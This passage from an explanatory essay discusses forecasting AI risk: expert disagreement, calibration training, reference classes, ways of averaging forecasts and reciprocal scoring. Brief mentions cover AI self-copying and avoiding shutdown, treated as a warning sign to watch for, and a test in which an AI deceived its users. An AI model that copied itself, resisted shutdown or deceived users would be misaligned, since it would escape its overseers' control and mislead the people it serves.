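In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with an *adversarial collaboration*, a joint study by people who disagree, like the one Kahneman and Hertwig did on the conjunction fallacy. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes the project. Eleven "concerned" participants, all specialists, and eleven "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, had eight weeks to discuss background reading, make forecasts and search for *cruxes*, questions whose answers by 2030 would most change their minds about the danger by 2100. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

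The two groups forecast the chance of an "existential catastrophe", which meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Even the concerned group's small fall was partly due to outside events. Of the six people who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay more attention to the risk after OpenAI released GPT-4.

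The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said such a demonstration would make them more concerned. If years passed without one, the concerned group would worry less. But the Institute calculated that the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, about 5%.

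The effect is small partly because people's present estimates already allow for what they expect to learn. In one of the Institute's illustrations, a sceptic gives catastrophe a 1% chance and thinks there is a 20% chance that some alarming event will happen by 2030. Her estimate will rise to 3.4% if the event happens and fall to 0.4% if it doesn't, so the weighted average is still 1%. The answer to a question can be quite informative for her and still leave her estimate far below that of someone who starts at 25%.

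The two groups agreed on more than their headline figures suggest. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, within the next thousand years. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

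Commenters on the Institute's summary accused both groups of bias. One argued that people who fear AI get to see themselves as some of the most important people in history, while superforecasters have little to lose by raising an estimate. He thought that a long argument that fails to persuade careful outsiders is probably weak. Another replied that the Institute had chosen these superforecasters because they were sceptical, so their refusal to change their minds was weak evidence of how persuasive the arguments are. The first commenter then pointed out that the superforecasters in the original tournament, whom nobody had chosen for their scepticism, had not been persuaded either. The concerned group was not a random sample. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, had recommended some of its members, and others came through the effective altruism community.

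### Bias or different starting assumptions

If both groups were reasonable, it may seem strange that they stayed so far apart. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes the mathematician Robert Aumann's theorem that rational people who start from identical probabilities cannot end with different ones if everyone's estimates and rationality are common knowledge among them. The forecasters' probabilities did differ, so either somebody was irrational or they started from different assumptions. The theorem doesn't establish which, and real people seldom start from identical probabilities.

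The Institute found that the two groups had different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, so rapid extinction is unlikely. The concerned group reasoned that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones extinct, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. Neither of these reference classes fits the case well.

CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* uses a die to explain how much people's probability estimates can differ through ignorance alone. One side of the die has a star, two are blank, and nobody has seen the other three. The chance of rolling a star is one in six if all the unseen sides are blank, and four in six if they all have stars. Two people who guess differently about those sides could give these two answers without either making a mistake in reasoning. CSET argues that most of the uncertainty about AI is this kind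 of ignorance, and that stating both limits can be more honest than choosing one probability between them.

Different starting points also explain why months of debate could fail to bring the estimates together. At 20% and 0.12%, the two groups' odds differed by a factor of about 200. If both groups saw strong evidence of danger and correctly multiplied their odds by ten, the sceptics would go from 0.12% to 1.2% and the concerned group from 20% to 71%, widening the gap from 20 percentage points to 70. Bringing the sceptics up to 20% would take more than three independent warnings as strong as the unbiased expert's in the earlier example. The participants mostly exchanged arguments that were already public, which should not move a well-read person very far.

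Scholars in other fields often keep their views too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked with an opponent whether either side had changed its beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% said it was complicated. The lack of agreement about AI is therefore only weak evidence that people who study it are unusually stubborn.

Bias probably still plays some part. Both groups found the question of whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030 very informative. The Institute thinks this is mostly because a trusted colleague's change of mind would signal important new information, but a wish to agree with friends would have the same effect. The Institute also noticed possible personality differences. The sceptics met deadlines more often and answered more emails, and early readers of the report suggested that the concerned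 group might be more open to new ideas.

Different starting assumptions explain the size and persistence of the gap better than bias does. They predict the different dates for AI taking over, the agreement about the next thousand years, and the failure of debate to close the gap. Bias better explains why people who fear AI overestimated how many others share their fear. This does not clear either group, because bias can also influence which assumption someone starts from. A person may assume that the world changes slowly because it usually has, or because the alternative is frightening, and her forecast would be the same either way.

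## Methods for correcting biased forecasts

A forecaster often can't tell whether bias has shaped her assumptions, but she can use methods that reduce particular errors. Psychologists have tested most of these methods on quiz questions or on events less than a year away. Few of the tests have used forecasts of new technology decades ahead, because few such forecasts have reached their target dates.

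### Calibration training

Calibration training mainly targets overprecision. In the usual version, people answer questions, say how sure they are, and then learn how often they were right at each level of confidence.

Moore and colleagues gave some forecasters in their geopolitical tournament about an hour of training. They taught them to ask how often similar events had happened, average several opinions, use statistical models where appropriate, and watch for excessive caution as well as overconfidence. The training halved their overconfidence over the following year. The benefits of earlier courses had faded and were mostly limited to the kind of question people practised on. But the tournament's forecasters were overconfident by only about three percentage points on average, so the gain was small. It is also unclear which of the four methods helped, because they were all taught together.

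Kelly and Mandel, in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested a commercial course on 70 Canadian analysts. Before and after the course, the analysts gave ranges for the populations of cities, meant to have a 90% chance of being right, and judged true-or-false statements about which of two cities was larger. The course takes three or four hours and teaches people to check their confidence with an imaginary bet. Someone who says she is 90% sure of an answer chooses between winning $1,000 if the answer is right and winning it on a wheel that pays out 90% of the time. If she prefers the wheel, she isn't 90% sure. She then assumes her answer is wrong, explains why it might be, and adjusts it.

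The analysts' ranges became much more reliable, though the published averages imply that their 90% ranges still contained the true population at most about three quarters of the time. On the true-or-false questions, they were underconfident before the course and more so afterward. Analysts who improved on one task were no more likely to improve on the other. Kelly and Mandel infer that the course mainly lowered analysts' confidence and did not teach them when to be confident. The study had no comparison group, so practice may explain some of the change.

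For a yes-or-no event, lower confidence means a probability closer to 50%. If a course like this affected forecasts about AI in the same way, a sceptic who gave extinction a 0.4% chance would raise that estimate and a pessimist who gave it 90% would lower theirs, whether or not either estimate had been wrong.

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (November 2026) tested a kind of training that requires fewer resources. Its 300 novices first judged 100 white blood cells and saw the right answer after each. They then judged 100 more, seeing an AI's prediction after each, and finally judged cells without any help. The AI was correct about 94% of the time. One group saw its original probabilities, which were underconfident. Another saw corrected probabilities, which were at most 10% or at least 90% for most cells, and the rest saw only its yes-or-no predictions.

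Only the people who saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated, and their calibration error fell by about a third. They did not improve more than the others at telling cancerous cells from healthy ones. They seem to have copied the AI's general caution without learning which cells were hard, and this helped because they had been overconfident. An AI that is nearly always right has to express near certainty to be well calibrated, which is a bad example for a novice who is right 70% of the time. The researchers tested everyone on one task in one session, so the benefit may not last or carry over to forecasting.

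Telling people the right answers often does not improve their calibration. Fischer (1982), in *Scoring-rule feedback and the overconfidence syndrome in subjective probability forecasting*, asked people to predict 40 students' grades and found that showing them the outcome each time had no effect. Martin and Mandel (2025), in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, gave some people fuller feedback, including a score for each answer and regular reports on whether they were too sure or not sure enough. In two experiments with 610 and 871 people, neither the fuller feedback nor the right answers alone improved calibration.

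Other researchers have had more success. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, found that feedback on people's performance reduced their overconfidence. Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice (2024), in *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, had 153 business students forecast American college football over 11 weeks. They found that less than half an hour of the harder version of their training modestly reduced overconfidence.

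In the experiments reported in *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts*, people who learned the outcomes stopped guessing so high, and the improvement lasted after the feedback stopped. But their guesses also became noisier, and in one experiment the extra noise cancelled the benefit of the smaller bias.

None of these studies tested forecasts of when a new technology will arrive, and none shows that training helps with forecasts decades ahead. Forecasters could practise on short-range questions about AI, which can be checked every few months, but the skill might not carry over to a forecast for 2050. The analysts' results are discouraging, because their improvement did not carry over between two kinds of question about city populations.

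### Reference-class forecasting

Reference-class forecasting targets the planning fallacy, and more generally the habit of judging a case only by its own details. The forecaster chooses a set of similar past cases, looks up how they turned out, and starts from that spread of results. She then adjusts for whatever is unusual about her own case. In 2004, the British government began using figures that Flyvbjerg's team had calculated from past cost overruns. Railway planners who wanted an even chance of staying within budget had to add 40% to their cost estimate, and those who wanted a four-in-five chance had to add 57%.

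Reference class forecasting works well when there are many comparable projects. In 2016, Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke compared it with standard project-management methods on data from real projects, and it gave the best forecasts of cost and duration. The closest test on new technology is a comparison of energy forecasts, in which simple models based on past costs were more accurate than experts, but those models predicted the costs of technologies that already existed.

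Transformative AI has no set of comparable projects, and the choice of class can change the answer enormously. Laplace's rule shows how much. If something has failed to happen in *n* trials, the chance that it will also fail to happen in the next *m* is

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1)

Researchers have been trying to build machines that think since about 1956, which makes 70 years without success. If each year is one trial, the chance of success in the next ten years is 1 − 71/81, or 12%, and the median date is 2098. But a year of research in 1960 involved far fewer people and far weaker computers than a year does now. If each unit of research is one trial instead, and the total amount of research ever done doubles every ten years, the next ten years will contain as many trials as all of history so far. The chance of success in those ten years is then about 50%, and the median date is 2037.

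Neither way of counting is clearly wrong, but both assume that AI could arrive at any moment, with no sign beforehand that it is getting closer. A forecaster who believes that recent systems are most of the way there will reject both. A forecaster who uses only the reference class that supports her existing view does not correct her bias.

Davies and Roy-Stang suggest helping people give base rates enough weight by presenting the rates as graphs, or by letting people draw samples from a distribution of possible AI futures, because such displays improved judgements in experiments on other topics. These methods could help someone understand what a median of 2098 or 2037 implies, but they can't determine which median to use.

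### Considering the opposite

Considering the opposite targets the tendency to look only for evidence that supports a view. In a 1984 experiment by Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same mixed evidence, and each side became surer of its view. People were less biased when told to ask whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had found the opposite, but not when told to be fair. Someone who dismisses a test in which an AI deceived its users could ask whether she would have accepted the same test if the AI had been honest.

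A forecaster with an AI timeline imagines that her date has passed without transformative AI and writes down why. She should then imagine that transformative AI arrived long before that date and explain that too. Listing reasons on only one side would move her estimate toward that side even if the reasons were weak, just as naming more diagnoses raised the doctors' probabilities.

The analysts' course included a version of this exercise, but Kelly and Mandel could not separate its effect from that of the other exercises. They suspect that it lowers confidence even in people who are already well calibrated. They also note that asking people to consider alternatives to their best guess has little experimental support. The writing exercise by Koriat and his colleagues did improve calibration, but they tested it on general-knowledge questions.

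### A full range of outcomes and several formats

Asking forecasters to assign probabilities to every possible outcome is another way to counter overprecision. The forecaster divides the future into periods, including "after 2100" and "never", and distributes 100% among them, so she has to consider dates she would otherwise have left out. Uriel Haran, Don Moore and Carey Morewedge reported in 2010 that ranges derived from such answers contained the true value much more often than ranges people stated directly, though still less often than the stated confidence level implied.

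The way a survey divides time into periods affects the forecasts it gets. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen found in 2005 that people tend to spread probability evenly over whatever categories a question lists. A survey that divides the years before 2040 into five periods and puts everything later into one will probably get earlier dates than one that uses a single period before 2040 and five after. A forecaster can check for this bias by answering with two different sets of periods.

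Forecasters can find this kind of error more generally by asking the same question in several formats. A careful forecaster would give the years by which she expects a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arrival. On another day, she would give the chances of arrival by fixed years. For a rare disaster, she would also give odds. If the answers disagree, she shouldn't simply keep the one she likes, because the disagreement shows that her estimate is at least that uncertain. It may also help her find a misunderstanding.

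Averaging answers, as AI Impacts does, may help a little. In 2009, Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig asked people to guess the dates of historical events, then to assume their guess was wrong and guess again. The average of the two guesses was slightly closer to the truth than the first guess.

### Averaging forecasts

Averaging many people's forecasts is meant to reduce random error. It can be done without knowing who is right, but the result depends on the kind of average used. If three forecasters give AI a 2%, 10% and 40% chance of causing a catastrophe, the mean is about 17% and the median is 10%.

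- The mean is (2 + 10 + 40) / 3, or 17%.
- The median is the middle forecast, 10%.
- To find the geometric mean of the odds, one first turns the probabilities into odds of 1/49, 1/9 and 2/3. Their product is 0.00151, and its cube root is 0.115. Odds of 0.115 to 1 are a probability of 0.115 / 1.115, or 10.3%.

The last two figures are close only by coincidence. Changing one forecast shows what each average is sensitive to.

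| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, 10%, 40% | 17% | 10% | 10.3% |
| 0.02%, 10%, 40% | 17% | 10% | 2.4% |
| 2%, 10%, 90% | 34% | 10% | 21% |

The mean of three forecasters' probabilities hardly changes if the sceptic's estimate falls a hundredfold, but one alarmed forecaster can double it. The geometric mean of the odds also responds strongly to the sceptic, so one absurdly small estimate can drag it down. The median ignores how extreme the outer forecasts are, which protects it from careless answers but also discards what a well-informed outlier knows. If exactly one of the three forecasters is right and there is no way to tell which, the mean is the correct probability.

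Some of the tournament's researchers also pushed the averaged forecast further from 50%, a step they called extremizing, because forecasters may know different things. If three forecasters start at even odds and each reaches 70% from separate evidence, the combined evidence justifies 93%, not the 70% average. If they all read the same report, the forecast should stay at 70%. Past results can show how far to push forecasts of elections. Nobody has such results for extinction by AI, so there is no similar way to check an adjustment such as squaring the odds, which would cut the 10.3% forecast to 1.3%.

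Averaging worked well in the 2022 tournament, where the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Yet both groups still underestimated AI's test scores, because averaging does not remove an error that everybody shares. Suppose each forecaster's date for a technology is five years too early because of a common assumption, and that individual errors scatter around this with a standard deviation of 12 years. For the average of *N* forecasters with independent individual errors,

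mean squared error = 5² + 12² / *N*

Averaging 100 forecasters instead of relying on one reduces the typical (root mean square) error from 13 years to 5.1, but adding more cannot reduce it below five because the remaining error is shared. Shared errors are likely when people read the same sources, work in the same companies, answer the same badly worded question, or learn one another's estimates before giving their own. Adding forecasters from other backgrounds can help if their errors differ. Moore and colleagues found that discussion in online teams improved accuracy, but they cite other research in which discussion made groups more overconfident, especially when the most confident members had the most influence. Writing down private estimates before talking is therefore a simple precaution.

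### Reciprocal scoring

Forecasters of distant events may wait decades to find out how they did, so scoring them on the outcome gives them little reason to be careful. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards people for predicting other people's forecasts. The organisers recruit people with good forecasting records and divide them at random into separate teams. Each person predicts the median forecast of the other team. The closest predictions earn the most, and a question about 2050 can be scored within days because the organisers don't have to wait for the outcome.

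Reciprocal scoring depends on each forecaster expecting the others to look for the truth. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, with a prize if all three agree. They could all say zero without any effort, all do a quick search and say 100 million, or all work hard and say 500 million. In each case, nobody would gain by changing their answer alone. But if everyone knows that one of them always works hard, the others can win only by working hard too.

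In the same paper, 1,284 members of the public forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and Covid cases, less than a month ahead. Some could win $100 for being closest to the truth, others for being closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and the rest through a lottery. The typical person in either of the first two groups was about 0.2 standard deviations more accurate than the typical person in the lottery group. People rewarded for matching the superforecasters made best guesses as accurate as those of people rewarded for matching the truth, but their full ranges scored slightly worse.

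This is good evidence that the method can motivate people on short-range questions, but it does not show that the method works for forecasts about 2050, where the superforecasters themselves may be wrong. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock drew a graph in which accuracy declines more slowly under reciprocal scoring as forecasts extend towards 2040, but it plots their expectations, not results. They also accept that two teams can agree because they share a misconception.

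Sempere (2022), in *Better scoring rules*, objects that the method resembles a Keynesian beauty contest, after the economist John Maynard Keynes's image of a newspaper competition in which readers win by choosing the faces that most other readers choose. Forecasters in such a contest have a reason to predict the mainstream opinion instead of reality. A simplified form of the model in the 2021 paper shows when this matters. A forecaster cares about being right with weight *α* and about the prize with weight *π*, and her best answer is

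(*α* × her own estimate + *π* × the forecast she expects from others) / (*α* + *π*)

A forecaster who expects the others to agree with her reports what she believes. But if she thinks the chance of a catastrophe is 20%, expects the others to say 2%, and cares three times as much about the prize for matching them as about accuracy, she will report (20 + 3 × 2) / 4, or 6.5%. A larger prize would move her report closer to 2%.

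Karger and colleagues reply that people will rarely expect bias from forecasters with strong records. They also argue that large teams solve the problem of private information. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰), so a forecaster who knows the fact does better by using it. This argument works for an obscure article but much less well for information from inside an AI company. If each person's chance is 1%, the other team will miss the fact about 60% of the time, and an employee who knows it may do better by ignoring it.

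One remedy for conformity is to pay extra to people who are right when the majority is wrong. *Optimal incentives for collective intelligence* (Bownds, 2017) describes a model of this by Richard Mann and Dirk Helbing. But the organisers would have to know who was right, which they can't yet know for forecasts about 2050. Predictions of what others will forecast are most useful alongside people's own forecasts, because a gap between the two shows who thinks the consensus is mistaken.

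### A timeline revised step by step

The forecaster whose median for transformative AI was 2038, with an 80% range of 2032 to 2044, can now revise her forecast. The table shows the dates by which she gives it a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. The 10% and 90% dates are the ends of her 80% range.

| Step | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her original forecast | 2032 | 2038 | 2044 |
| Correct for her calibration record | 2030 | 2039 | 2050 |
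| Add reference classes | 2030 | 2041 | 2134 |
| Consider the opposite, across all periods | 2029 | 2040 | 2089 |
| Average with a second question format | 2030 | 2043 | 2094 |
| Take the median of three forecasters | 2030 | 2041 | 2085 |

The forecaster's 80% ranges on short-range AI questions have contained the correct answer only half the time, so she widens the curve as before and drops the years before 2027. She then averages the probabilities for every date, giving this forecast half the weight and the forecasts from the two ways of counting past failures a quarter each. Her median moves by two years and the late end of her range by more than eighty.

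The blended forecast gives a 10% chance of arrival before 2030 and a 12% chance of arrival after 2099. The forecaster imagines that each has happened and tries to explain how. She finds an early arrival more plausible than she had thought, because AI could speed up its own development, so she raises that figure to 14%. The only explanations she can think of for a late arrival are a lasting ban or a collapse of civilisation, so she halves that figure to 6%. She leaves the 2030s at 36% and the 2040s at 25%, and assigns the remaining 19% to the rest of the century.

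A week later she answers again, this time giving the chances of arrival by fixed years. Her answers imply 2031, 2046 and 2099, and she averages each date with the matching one from her earlier answer. Two colleagues followed the same steps separately. One got 2028, 2035 and 2060, and the other got 2031, 2041 and 2085. The last row gives the middle date in each column. The figures in the last three steps are invented. She could also enter a reciprocal scoring contest, which would give her a score within days but would not change her range.

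The start of her range hardly moved in any step. The end depended mostly on the reference classes, and her choice there was arbitrary. That step would have put the end at 2054 if she had given half the weight to counting research and none to counting years, and at 2311 if she had counted only years.
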